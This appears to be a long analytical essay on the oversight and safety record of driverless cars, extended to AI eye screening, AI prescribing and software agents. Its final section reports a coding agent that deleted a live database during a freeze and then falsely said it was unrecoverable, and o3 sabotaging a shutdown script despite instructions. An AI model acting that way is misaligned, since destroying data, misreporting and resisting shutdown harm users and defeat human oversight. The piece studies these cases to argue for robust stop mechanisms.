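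Koopman's later work is more precise. In *What's the Deal with Robotaxi Remote Assistants?*, he accepts that nobody overseas is steering the cars, but argues that remote agents perform parts of the driving task, such as deciding whether a light is red. In *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems*, he replaces the choice between driver and assistant with six roles: operator, supervisor, decision-maker, responder, standby and maintainer. The agent who answered the question about the school bus seems to have been a decision-maker, and the one who called 911 a responder. Neither was a supervisor, because neither was watching the car before it asked for help. Waymo's cars can therefore operate independently in the strong sense while people still make some of the decisions that safety depends on.

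What the company calls these people also affects who answers for their mistakes. In *Laundering Accountability with Embodied AI*, Koopman treats that question as the real issue. Treating the agent as only an adviser could leave a responsibility gap, while calling the agent a driver could create a moral crumple zone. Koopman doubts that blaming replaceable remote workers would make roads safer. The company wrote the question, trained the agent and decided what the car would do with a wrong answer, so it is the most plausible party to hold responsible for all three.

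### Tesla's remote drivers

Tesla does let its staff drive cars remotely. It told Markey in a letter dated 26 March 2026 that remote operators normally answer requests from the car or the passenger, and can nudge the car a short distance, change its destination or reboot its systems. As a last resort, they may take direct control of a car that has stopped or is moving at no more than 2 mph, and then drive it at up to 10 mph. Tesla says this allows them to get a car out of a bad position without waiting for somebody to reach it.

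The speed limit reduces how far a car travels during the delay. At 10 mph, a car travels about four feet in 300 milliseconds, compared with 20 feet at 45 mph. Research cited by Markey's office suggests remote driving can become dangerous at that delay. Intruders could also exploit the remote connection, though Tesla encrypts it and limits what a remote operator can do. Aurora designed its lorries to accept no remote steering or braking, even from its own staff.

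Waymo's design is closer to Tesla's than the slogan "advice, not control" suggests. If a Waymo car has stopped on a fast road, a specially trained agent can use a tool to prompt it to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles. As of February 2026, nobody had used the tool outside training.

A Tesla is not operating independently while someone in an office is driving it. Two minutes of remote driving a month would hardly change how independent the car is the rest of the time, but remote driving on every other trip would make this a different kind of service. Markey's office therefore found Tesla's refusal to say how often it happens especially worrying.

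The question of what people still do for driverless cars became more pressing over the summer, because by August Tesla seemed to have removed the safety monitors from its cars in Austin. In late May it had only 42 robotaxis in Texas, against Waymo's 577, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla Reveals Its Texas Robotaxi Fleet Is Dwarfed by Waymo’s* (2026). The Next Web's *Tesla’s Austin robotaxis are now fully driverless, tracking shows* reports that none of the 170 rides logged over two weeks, in 54 cars, had a monitor on board. The count covers only rides recorded by contributors to Robotaxi Tracker, a crowdsourced project. The same article describes a passenger's video of a Tesla driving through a line of plastic bollards that had stood there since at least February 2024. The car probably did not request human help before doing so.

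*'A Storm of Cybercabs'* (Condon, 2026) reports that on 3 September Tesla sent out dozens of Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or brake pedal. *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* (Hale, 2026) gives the number on the Texas register by late November, but riders had logged only 518, and a registered car isn't necessarily carrying passengers. The officer at the Austin shooting could not have climbed into a Cybercab and driven it away, so cars with fewer controls for people on the spot may have a greater need for someone who can move them remotely.

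### When every car asks at once

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights on major routes. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles stop and take turns. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But in the early days of the service, Waymo had set the cars to ask a human agent for confirmation at some of these junctions. So many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and cars waiting for answers added to the jams.

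Some invented numbers show how quickly this can happen. Suppose 70 agents each take 30 seconds per request, so together they handle 140 a minute. On a normal day the cars send 50 a minute and nobody waits. If a power cut raises that to 200, the queue grows by 60 every minute. After ten minutes, 600 cars are waiting, and the next car to request help will wait more than four minutes, probably in the middle of a junction. A company that staffs for an ordinary evening will have too few agents when conditions like these mean all its cars need help at once.

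Extra staff would have solved only part of the problem. The power cut also knocked out mobile networks, as Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports, and an agent can't help a car that has no connection. Some stalled robotaxis were blocking others. Stanford CIS notes that clearing such a jam may require moving certain cars first, which is hard if each request covers only one car.

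The delays affected emergency services. At a later city hearing, officials described at least three Waymo cars that between them delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, according to San Francisco's transportation authority, SFCTA. Waymo was also slow to answer the hotline that emergency workers could call to have a car moved. The company apologised and agreed with the city that it relied too much on emergency workers to clear its stranded cars.

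Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Testing a single car would never have revealed the problem. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, concluded that governments need to regulate remote operations, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

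Tesla's service in California still had drivers at the wheel, and in February 2026 the company told the state's regulator that this made the service more reliable than Waymo's. Tesla was right on the narrow point that a driver in the car never has to wait for remote staff to answer. Waymo instead gave its cars information about power cuts, so that they could cross junctions where the traffic lights were out more decisively and ask for help less often. This removes a human check, but that check had already stopped working at the scale of Waymo's fleet.

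### If nobody answers

The simplest way to find out how far a car depends on people is to ask what happens when it requests help and nobody replies. A level 2 car that needs its driver and gets no response may hit something. A car in independent operation should be able to make itself safe. The seven companies' letters describe what their staff can do and, in most cases, what the vehicle does without them:

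| Company | What remote staff can do | If nobody answers or the connection fails |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice | Lorry makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway |
| May Mobility | Suggest or approve driving choices | Not stated |
| Motional | Approve the car's plan or suggest another path | Car moves to a safe position, or stays in one, and stops |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | Car brings itself to a safe state |
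| Tesla | Drive the car at up to 10 mph | Not stated |
| Waymo | Suggest a path; prompt a stopped car forward at 2 mph | Car drives on until it finds somewhere to pull over |
| Zoox | Suggest a path | Car can pull over by itself |

These are the companies' own descriptions of their designs. Markey's office objects that the companies assume a car can always reach a safe place without guidance. In San Francisco, some cars stayed in the road while they waited for an answer.

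When nobody answers a driverless car's request for help, the harm depends on where the car is waiting. Without a reply, the Waymo car in Austin would probably have kept waiting for the school bus, as the law required. A car that waits in front of a fire station could cost someone their life. Germany's arrangement, with a minimal risk condition and a technical supervisor on call, doesn't guarantee that the road behind a stopped vehicle is clear.

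A regulator could test this by having a company cut the connection to one car, and then to fifty cars in the same district, since a fleet that passes easily with one might fail badly with fifty. Crews would stand by to move the cars, and inspectors would record where each one stopped, how long it blocked a lane, and whether an ambulance could get past.

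## What the crash record of driverless cars shows

The case for letting cars drive with nobody watching depends on whether they hurt fewer people than human drivers do, and only Waymo has published enough data to check. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million *rider-only miles* (miles with no human driver in the car). It reports 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 82% fewer crashes causing any injury (0.67 per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers).

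The figures cover Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area, and they include crashes that were entirely someone else's fault. Waymo calculates them itself, but it starts from crash reports it must file with NHTSA, and it publishes the data so that others can repeat the work. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* quotes Carol Flannagan of the University of Michigan, who thinks the company now drives enough miles for a direct comparison with people. It is harder to find out how often people crash.

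### How the human benchmark works

A robotaxi's sensors register every scrape, and until June 2025 American companies had to report almost any contact, but human drivers often don't report minor scrapes. Any comparison therefore needs a *human benchmark*, an estimate of how often human drivers would have had the same kinds of crash on comparable roads. Waymo takes its method from a peer-reviewed study of its first 56.7 million rider-only miles, which its own researchers, Kusano and colleagues, published in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025.

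The human crash rates used for comparison with Waymo's are based on police crash records and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates. They cover only passenger vehicles and exclude freeways, where Waymo has driven little. They also count crashed vehicles instead of crashes, because Waymo's figures count each of its own cars that crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. Counting crashes would make people look almost twice as safe as they are, since American police recorded 1.9 crashes per million miles in 2022 but 3.3 crashed vehicles.

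NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so the next step adjusts the human rate to include them. For every 68 injury crashes in the records, the benchmark counts 100. Without this correction, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's advantage from 82% to 74%. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries or for crashes that set off an airbag, so if some of those also go unreported, the benchmark understates how often human drivers have them.

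The last step adjusts for where the cars drive. Suppose people in some city have six injury crashes per million miles in the centre and two in the suburbs, and do a quarter of their driving in the centre, so they average three. A taxi that does three-quarters of its driving in the centre should be compared with a rate of five, because that is what people would average if they drove where it does. Waymo makes this adjustment by dividing each city into a fine grid. It can't yet adjust for time of day, because the mileage data are annual averages.

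A study from outside Waymo gives some idea of how much these choices matter. Teoh and colleagues compared Waymo's more serious driverless crashes with police records covering 222 billion miles of human driving. They left out robotaxi crashes too minor for a person to report, rather than correcting for unreported human crashes, and when in doubt they counted the crash against the car. They did not adjust for which streets the cars used. By this method, Waymo's crash rate was 68% below that of human drivers, with a 95% confidence interval from 60% to 75%.

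The two human benchmarks agree closely in some cities. Without the correction for unreported crashes, Waymo's benchmark for injury crashes in Phoenix is 1.33 per million miles, the same as Teoh and colleagues' figure, and the two differ by only about 2% in Los Angeles. In San Francisco, though, Waymo's is about 3.6 times as high, probably because Teoh and colleagues averaged over the whole built-up area, while Waymo gives most weight to the dense streets where its cars do most of their driving. Waymo's approach is more suitable for judging its own cars, but it makes the San Francisco result depend heavily on one statistical adjustment.

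Comparing Waymo's current injury rates with Teoh and colleagues' human rates gives an estimate that is very unfavourable to Waymo. It counts every minor injury alleged after a Waymo crash, but only human crashes recorded by police, on streets that are easier on average. The two sets of rates also cover different periods. Waymo's rates are still 47% to 63% lower in the four cities that appear in both datasets. Its true advantage is probably much larger, and it would take a serious error, not just a debatable choice of benchmark, to make it disappear.

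### Empty cars and rear-end crashes

Driverless cars are also often empty, which reduces injuries regardless of how well they drive. Of the 64 driverless Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues judged worth reporting, 31 involved a car with nobody in it. About 81% of these 31 crashes damaged only property, compared with 55% of the crashes in which the Waymo had people on board. If the empty cars had carried passengers and their crashes had hurt people as often as the others did, there would have been roughly 40% more injury crashes. Raising Waymo's current injury-crash rate by that much would still leave it about 75% below the benchmark.

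Airbag deployments are a useful check on the injury figure, since airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car. Waymo had 82% fewer crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed than the benchmark, the same reduction as for injuries.

Empty driving can also harm people by adding traffic. Unlike a private car, a robotaxi has to drive to its next passenger, so replacing one mile of private driving may take two miles of robotaxi driving. At Waymo's reported injury rate, those two miles would still carry only about 36% of the risk of the mile they replaced. The benefit would disappear only if replacing each mile took more than five miles of robotaxi driving.

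The kinds of crash that Waymo's cars avoid suggest that most of the advantage comes from the driving. The benchmark predicts 404 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, and Waymo had 15. It predicts 72 single-vehicle injury crashes, such as running off the road, and Waymo had two. For crashes that injured a pedestrian, the figures are 93 and seven. The smallest improvement is in rear-end crashes, where the benchmark predicts 169 and Waymo had 88, nearly half of all its injury crashes.

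In Teoh and colleagues' data, other drivers ran into the back of Waymo's cars about 40% less often than into the back of human-driven ones. That difference could just about be due to chance, so the safest reading is that Waymo's cars get hit from behind no more often than human-driven cars do. This counts against the plausible suspicion that the cars brake oddly and people run into them. Waymo's cars also hit the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did.

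Some harms come from running a taxi service rather than from driving. The newsletter Understanding AI reviewed 45 of Waymo's most serious crashes and judged that very few were Waymo's fault, but three involved a passenger opening a door into somebody's path. Better driving can't prevent those crashes, but a warning or a door that stays locked until a cyclist has passed might.

### Three serious crashes instead of 58

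The 95% figure comes from very few crashes. Waymo reports 55 fewer serious crashes than the benchmark predicts. If that is a 95% reduction, human drivers would have had about 58 such crashes and Waymo must have had three. The percentages for each city are consistent with two of Waymo's crashes in San Francisco, one in Phoenix and none elsewhere.

With so few events, luck could easily have made the count one or six instead of three. The standard way to allow for this is to find the range of underlying averages that could plausibly have produced a count of three. If the cars averaged 8.8 serious crashes over this distance, they would have three or fewer only 2.5% of the time, and if they averaged 0.6, they would have three or more only 2.5% of the time. These two averages are the ends of the 95% confidence interval, and they equal 15% and 1% of the 58 crashes expected of human drivers. Allowing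 for luck alone, Waymo's cars therefore have between 85% and 99% fewer serious crashes than human drivers.

That interval doesn't allow for errors in the benchmark. More than half of the 58 expected crashes are in San Francisco, where the benchmark is most open to dispute. If the San Francisco benchmark were 3.6 times too high, the expected total for human drivers would be about 34 serious crashes, and Waymo's reduction would be 91%.

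The count of three may also be too low. Waymo's figures through December 2025 implied three serious crashes in 170.7 million miles. The cars then drove another 100 million miles, in which human drivers would have had about 20 serious crashes, and the count stayed the same. At its earlier rate, Waymo would have had about two more, with about a 17% chance of none, so this could be luck. But Waymo classes a crash as serious only if the police reported it as serious, and it marks the case "unknown" if it can't get the report in time. Later reports could therefore raise the total. Even with six more serious crashes, Waymo would still be 84% below the benchmark.

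### Why deaths are harder to count

Deaths are much rarer than injuries, so the same miles provide much less evidence about them. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND calculated how far automated cars would have to drive without killing anyone to show, with 95% confidence, that they were at least as safe as human drivers. If human drivers cause *r* deaths per mile, a car exactly as dangerous would drive *n* miles without a death with a probability of e^(−*rn*). That probability falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3, so the distance needed is about 3 divided by *r*. The American rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death.

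The same formula works for less severe crashes. The first three rows of the table use Waymo's benchmarks. The row for deaths uses a figure from Teoh and colleagues for human drivers on city streets, about one fatal crash per 45 million miles. Their rate is twice RAND's, partly because they count every vehicle in a fatal crash. The last column assumes the fleet drives four million miles a week.

| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Miles needed with no such crash | Time for Waymo's fleet |
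|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million | A day and a half |
| Airbag deployment | 1.61 | 1.9 million | Three days |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million | Under four weeks |
| Death | 0.022 | 136 million | About eight months |

Waymo has now driven almost exactly the 275 million miles in RAND's calculation, but not without a death. By late August 2026, its cars had been in three fatal collisions, none of which was considered Waymo's fault, according to Westword. In two of them, another vehicle hit the back of an empty Waymo. One Waymo was stopped in traffic. The other was turning into a car park in Tempe in September 2025 and had slowed, with its signal on, to let a pedestrian cross the entrance, according to a copy of Waymo's federal report in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*. A motorcycle hit its rear corner, the rider fell into the road, and another car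 then hit the motorcycle.

The third death was in Dallas on a Friday night in August 2026. Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)*, reports that a man stepped into the road and an SUV doing about 35 mph threw him some 30 feet into the path of an empty Waymo. By Waymo's account, its car had detected him from 150 feet away and had already slowed from 24 mph to about 5 mph in case he crossed. He hit its left rear side, and the car stopped. The crash began much like the Cruise case in San Francisco, but the Waymo did not drive on with a person underneath it.

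The comparison should include crashes in which Waymo was blameless, because the human benchmark also includes blameless crashes, such as being hit from behind at a red light. At Teoh and colleagues' rate, human drivers would have had about six fatal crashes over the 271.3 million miles to June 2026, and Waymo had two. That is encouraging, but drivers with the average human rate would have two or fewer over that distance about 6% of the time. Waymo would have needed about 285 million miles with two fatal crashes to show with 95% confidence that its rate is lower than the human one, and with three it needs about 350 million. The required mileage grows with every fatal crash, including those that no driver could have prevented. In November 2026, an oncoming driver travelling at speed hit a stopped Waymo in Phoenix and was left in a critical condition, according to The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle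 crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection*.

Waymo accepts that it can't yet show a statistically significant difference in deaths, so it doesn't publish a separate rate for them. It points instead to simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These simulations are useful because they test the software in situations that have killed people, but they can't include new kinds of fatal mistake that the software itself might make.

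On city streets where Waymo operates, its cars injure people far less often than average human drivers do. They very probably kill fewer people too, though the evidence for this is weaker. Whether the average driver is the right standard is a separate question, but Waymo also does far better than people driving newer cars. In a study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re of insurance claims over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers in general and 90% fewer than people driving recent models.

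The figures come from cities with little or no snowfall and exclude freeways, so these findings don't apply to snowy roads or freeways. Waymo has begun driving on freeways, and in 2026 it recalled its software because a car might enter a closed freeway construction zone and continue at speed, a fault that its record on city streets had not revealed. According to NHTSA's notice, the company restricted freeway driving while it worked on a remedy.

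### The school buses

A car can also do something dangerous repeatedly without affecting its crash rate, as long as nobody gets hurt. In the autumn of 2025, cameras on school buses in Austin began recording Waymo's cars illegally passing buses that had stopped for children. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars would stop or begin to stop for the bus, but in some circumstances set off again before the bus had switched off its flashing lights or pulled in its stop arm.

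Schools in Austin counted 19 violations in which Waymo cars drove past stopped school buses, and schools in Atlanta reported six more. In one of the Austin cases, a student was crossing the street when the car set off. NHTSA opened an investigation in October, and Waymo wrote to the Austin schools on 5 November to reassure them. According to School Bus Fleet, the schools recorded five more violations after the letter. In December, Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 cars. It said an update it had finished installing by 17 November had already made a meaningful improvement, as Shepardson (2025) reported in *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses*.

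Almost a year later, on 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a further inquiry, covering 2,895 cars, into whether the update had worked. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), most of the incidents happened after Waymo said every affected car had the fix. In at least one of them, in January, a remote agent gave a wrong answer, so the software may not explain them all.

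This case weakens one of the best arguments for driverless cars, that a single update can repair a whole fleet. An update corrects every car only if the engineers have understood the fault. Otherwise every car goes on making the same mistake while the company believes it has fixed the problem. Here, people found out that the mistake was continuing only because the buses had cameras, which neither Waymo nor NHTSA had installed.

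Human drivers pass stopped school buses too, but nobody has published how many stopped buses Waymo's cars encountered and what share they passed, so a fair comparison isn't possible. The company must have a good estimate, since its cars record their surroundings. If they passed one bus in 10,000, they might be doing better than the drivers around them, though schools could still reasonably expect more of a machine that doesn't get impatient. Regulators could ask for the same figures on other serious mistakes that seldom cause a crash, such as running red lights or driving into the scene of a fire.

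A crash rate also leaves out crashes that the car causes without touching anyone. Waymo counts a crash only if its vehicle hits something or is hit, because police records count human drivers' crashes the same way. If a robotaxi stops suddenly and two other cars collide while avoiding it, the comparison leaves out that crash. Crash rates also leave out delays that the car causes. The Waymo that a police officer had to move during the Austin shooting had blocked an ambulance, according to The Texas Tribune. Officials said that this did not significantly hinder their response, but a longer delay could have led to a death without changing Waymo's crash rate.

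### The child in Santa Monica

Counting a crash doesn't always show how well the car drove. At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a nine-year-old girl got out of a car that was queuing near her school in Santa Monica, California. She ran into the road between that car and the large SUV in front of it. An empty Waymo coming the other way at 17 mph braked but hit her with its right front corner, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). She got up and walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

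The car was well within the 25 mph speed limit at that spot. But it had left a 15 mph zone only about 40 feet earlier, and it was passing a line of stopped cars outside a school at drop-off time. NHTSA is investigating whether it drove cautiously enough for those conditions and how it behaved after the impact.

Reacting quickly is different from driving cautiously. A computer may well have braked sooner than any person could after the girl appeared, but a careful driver might still have done better by expecting a child to run out and slowing down beforehand. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car doing 10 mph needs only about a third of the distance it needs at 17 mph. Waymo's injury count gives this crash the same weight as a sore neck from a bump at traffic lights. The average combines a few miles near schools with millions of miles elsewhere, so it can't show whether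 the cars go past schools too fast.

### New software and new cities

Waymo's totals combine every version of its software since the service began. The company correctly says that splitting the miles into smaller groups would make the comparisons less certain, but passengers ride only in the current version. In May 2026, Waymo also began carrying passengers in a new car model with new sensors, and that model can account for very few of the 271.3 million miles.

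The good record makes a decline in safety hard to detect. With three serious crashes in 271.3 million miles, a fleet that drives four million miles a week would have one about every 23 weeks. If an update made the cars twice as dangerous, they would have one about every 11 weeks, and it could take years to be sure of the change. Minor crashes would reveal a change sooner, as *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* pointed out in 2020, when the company had only 6.1 million miles of supervised driving. At the current rate there are two or three injury crashes a week, so a doubling would probably show within a couple of months. But a fault that appears only in rare and deadly situations, such as the smoke that Zoox's cars might have missed, could leave the number of minor crashes unchanged.

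New cities pose the same problem. In Teoh and colleagues' study, Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 3% higher than that of human drivers. This was based on two crashes in a little over half a million miles during the service's first few months, so the true rate could have been several times higher or far lower. By June 2026 Waymo had driven 21 million miles in Austin, and its rate of injury crashes there was 84% below its benchmark.

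The mistake can also favour the company. Waymo's figures show 100% fewer serious crashes than human drivers in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two over the same distance, with a 15% chance of having none. The 100% figure mostly reflects how little the cars have driven there, though the reduction in injury crashes in Atlanta is well established.

Even so, the overall pattern favours Waymo. Its reduction in injury crashes was 82% in December 2025, March 2026 and June 2026, although the company added 100 million miles and a new city over that period. If each new area had brought a surge of crashes, the average should have started to get worse.

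### Other companies

Only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), so no other robotaxi operator has a comparable record. Dallas Observer's *AI, take the wheel* reports 16 robotaxi crashes in Dallas and Austin after Uber launched a human-monitored service in Dallas in December 2025. That count is hard to judge without the mileage, because 16 crashes might be a good record over ten million miles, depending on how severe they were, but would be a bad one over half a million.

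The little evidence that exists suggests that operators differ a great deal. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that Cruise crashed more often per mile in San Francisco than Waymo did, though Cruise had driven less than a million driverless miles and Waymo about a million. Teoh and colleagues couldn't calculate a crash rate for Cruise, so they compared types of crash. Vehicles hit each other at right angles in 29% of Cruise's more serious driverless crashes and 17% of Waymo's. The operator's own car was, or may have been, the main contributor in 22% of Cruise's crashes and 16% of Waymo's. These differences could be due to chance, because Cruise had only 41 crashes and Waymo 64.

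*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) extends this approach to every company that reports to NHTSA. It compares the mix of crashes that driverless cars have with the mix for human drivers, so it doesn't need mileage data. If few of a company's crashes happen at intersections, its cars probably handle intersections relatively well. The findings are consistent with Waymo's claim that its cars are especially good at intersections. But the mix can't show whether the cars are safe, because a company that crashed ten times as often in every situation would have the same mix.

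A new company could still produce useful evidence of safety fairly soon. By the table's calculations, it would need less than a million miles without an injury crash to show that it beat the human benchmark used for Waymo, and about 14 million miles without a serious crash to beat the benchmark for those. It would also have to publish its mileage and have a benchmark for its own cities. Until then, Waymo's record is no more evidence for its competitors' cars than one airline's safety record is for another's. Tesla's early results in Austin, with monitors on board, are a reason not to assume that competitors will match Waymo's record.

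### A record of cars and people together

Throughout these miles, Waymo's remote agents answered queries from the cars, and its crews collected cars that got stuck. The crash record therefore measures the safety of the whole operation, and doesn't show how often the cars would have crashed without that help. A company that ran the same cars with half as many agents, or with badly trained ones, could not expect the same results.

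Crash reports don't currently show how much remote agents matter, because NHTSA's form has a single category for remote staff, whether they drive the car or only advise it. Teoh and colleagues found that Cruise's driverless crashes were all in that category, while Waymo's were all under "none", even though Waymo uses remote assistance. If NHTSA made companies report any advice a person gave the car in the minute before a crash, researchers could begin to separate the crashes that agents helped to cause from those in which they played no part. To learn how many crashes the agents prevent, researchers would also need records of the requests that ended safely, which the companies have so far refused to share.

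## How far the case for driverless cars extends to other systems

Anyone with enough mileage data and police records can check whether Waymo's cars hurt fewer people than human drivers do. Few other jobs that people might hand to a machine are so easy to check, and driving has further advantages:

- A company can keep its cars to certain streets and certain weather.
- A car that can't go on can usually stop without hurting anyone.
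- Most mistakes show within seconds, and a large fleet makes enough of them for engineers to learn from.
- People agree that crashes are bad, and they can count them.
- Millions of people do the same job on the same roads, which provides a benchmark.

Even driving only partly has these features, since a car that stops can block an ambulance and a crash rate doesn't count the times a car passes a stopped school bus. But the fewer of these features another system has, the less evidence Waymo's record provides about letting that system run without human monitoring.

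### Diagnosing eye disease without a doctor

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels at the back of the eye, and people often notice nothing until they have lost some of their sight. Regular examinations catch the damage in time to treat it, but many people with diabetes skip them. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first device to diagnose this damage without a clinician interpreting the image. A clinic assistant photographs both eyes, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises another test in twelve months.

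The company's founder, Michael Abràmoff, and colleagues published the pivotal trial that year in *npj Digital Medicine*. At ten primary care sites, staff with no experience of eye photography took pictures of the eyes of 900 people with diabetes. A specialist reading centre then judged the same eyes from more detailed images. Among the 819 people whose results the researchers could compare, the software detected about 87% of those with more than mild disease and correctly gave a negative result to about 91% of those without it. Both figures exceeded the minimums set in advance, 85% and 82.5%. Abràmoff and colleagues also cite older studies in which ophthalmologists, examining eyes in the usual way, caught between 33% and 73% of cases by a similar standard.

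So this system has a narrow domain, a human benchmark and a safe stop. If the photographs are too poor, the software gives no result and the patient sees a specialist. But a safe stop has drawbacks in a clinic, as it does on the road. Emma Beede and colleagues (2020) followed a similar Google system in Thai clinics, where the software rejected 21% of 1,838 images, many of them taken in badly lit rooms. Some patients with no sign of disease then had to travel to another clinic on another day.

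Eye screening provides much worse feedback than driving. Of 1,000 patients, 100 of them with the disease, the software would miss about 13 and send about 84 healthy people to a specialist. The specialist soon discovers the unnecessary referrals, but nobody examines the 13 missed patients because they got the all-clear. The disease usually progresses slowly, so next year's test may catch it, but if an update made the software miss twice as many people, a clinic might not find out for years. The clinic could re-examine a random sample of patients who got the all-clear, but only about one in 64 of them would have the disease, so it would take several hundred examinations to notice the change.

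The FDA has since cleared rival systems, and American doctors have had a billing code for the test since 2021. Use grew slowly at first. Kevin Wu and colleagues found only about 15,000 insurance claims for it up to mid-2023, although some 38 million people in the country have diabetes. The benefit may be greatest for people whom nobody would otherwise examine. In a randomised trial by Risa Wolf and colleagues (2024), every young person offered the automated test at their diabetes clinic completed it, while only 22% of those referred to an eye doctor had an examination within six months.

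Abràmoff has argued that a company selling a diagnosis made without a doctor should accept liability for it, and IDx took out malpractice insurance. An injured patient therefore gets a clearer answer about who is liable than many drivers of partly automated cars do.

### Prescribing in stages

Utah has gone further and let software decide on treatment. *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) describes a one-year pilot in which Nolla Health's platform issues first prescriptions for topical acne treatments. The software can choose only from a short list of treatments, and the state monitors the pilot, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. Another company's AI was already renewing prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines in Utah, but renewals rely on a doctor's earlier decision, while Nolla's software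 makes the initial decision itself.

Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that doctors reduce their oversight in three stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, which puts a human in the loop. For patients 101 to 500, physicians review each decision afterwards. From then on, they check a weekly sample, so most patients get a prescription that no doctor sees.

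The arithmetic used for deaths per mile also shows how much these stages can establish. If physicians find no serious mistake in 100 prescriptions, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. After 500 without a mistake, it could still be as high as 0.6%. A rate of 0.6% may be acceptable for creams that mostly cause irritation when wrongly prescribed, but it would be alarming for blood thinners. The weekly sample can also be slow to reveal a problem. If physicians checked 20 prescriptions a week and 1% of all prescriptions were wrong, they would have only an 18% chance of seeing a mistake in any given week.

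Physicians also have to recognise the mistakes, but people who see a computer's recommendation first tend to follow it. Utah could make the early stages more useful by having physicians choose a treatment for some patients before seeing what the software chose.

Acne is a sensible place to start because patients can see within weeks whether a cream works and can stop using it. The software can stop safely by refusing to prescribe and sending the patient to a doctor. As with the cars, this works only if the software flags the case as uncertain. Some acne creams, such as tazarotene, are unsuitable in pregnancy, and a patient who answers a question wrongly may be prescribed one without any such flag. Gradual withdrawal of supervision would suit riskier medicines only if each stage included more patients as the risk increased, so that a drug that could kill one patient in 10,000 did not go unsupervised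 after 500 patients.

### What a safe stop means for a software agent

A software agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that carries out a task in many steps using tools such as a web browser or a company's database. Mitchell and colleagues rank agents by what the program can do. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang instead rank them by the user's role, which may be operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An approver steps in only when the agent is stuck or needs permission for something risky, much as a remote assistant does for a robotaxi. An observer can read the log and press an emergency stop.

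Feng and colleagues argue that a developer can choose an agent's level of autonomy separately from its ability. The same model can ask before every step or not at all. In practice, users often make this choice. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Claude's developer Anthropic, examined how people used the company's coding agent. New users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. As they gain experience, users seem to move from approving each step (being "in the loop") to watching and intervening when needed (being "on the loop"). This could be well-founded trust or the beginning of complacency, and someone would have to count the mistakes that users missed to tell which.

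An agent can stop instantly, which a car cannot, but stopping may not be safe if the agent has left something half done. In July 2025 a coding agent from Replit deleted a customer's live database during a freeze on changes, then wrongly told him that nobody could restore it. Stopping the agent a minute later would not have brought the data back, and it was recovered only because there was a backup.

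A safe stop for an agent should therefore mean that no step is left half finished, somebody can undo the steps already taken, and the agent no longer has access to accounts and tools. Databases have long done part of this with "transactions", which either complete every step or cancel them all. Emails and payments are harder because nobody can reliably take them back, but an agent could hold them for approval or delay them by an hour. Anthropic judged that only 0.8% of agents' actions in its data were irreversible, but at that rate an agent that takes 500 actions in a day would still take about four irreversible ones.

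The agent must also be unable to disable its own stop switch. In 2025 Palisade Research gave OpenAI's model o3 a series of problems and warned it that a script would shut the computer down partway through. In 7 of 100 runs, the model sabotaged the script despite an instruction to allow the shutdown. Newer models may behave better, but a company shouldn't have to rely on that when it can put the stop switch on a different machine.

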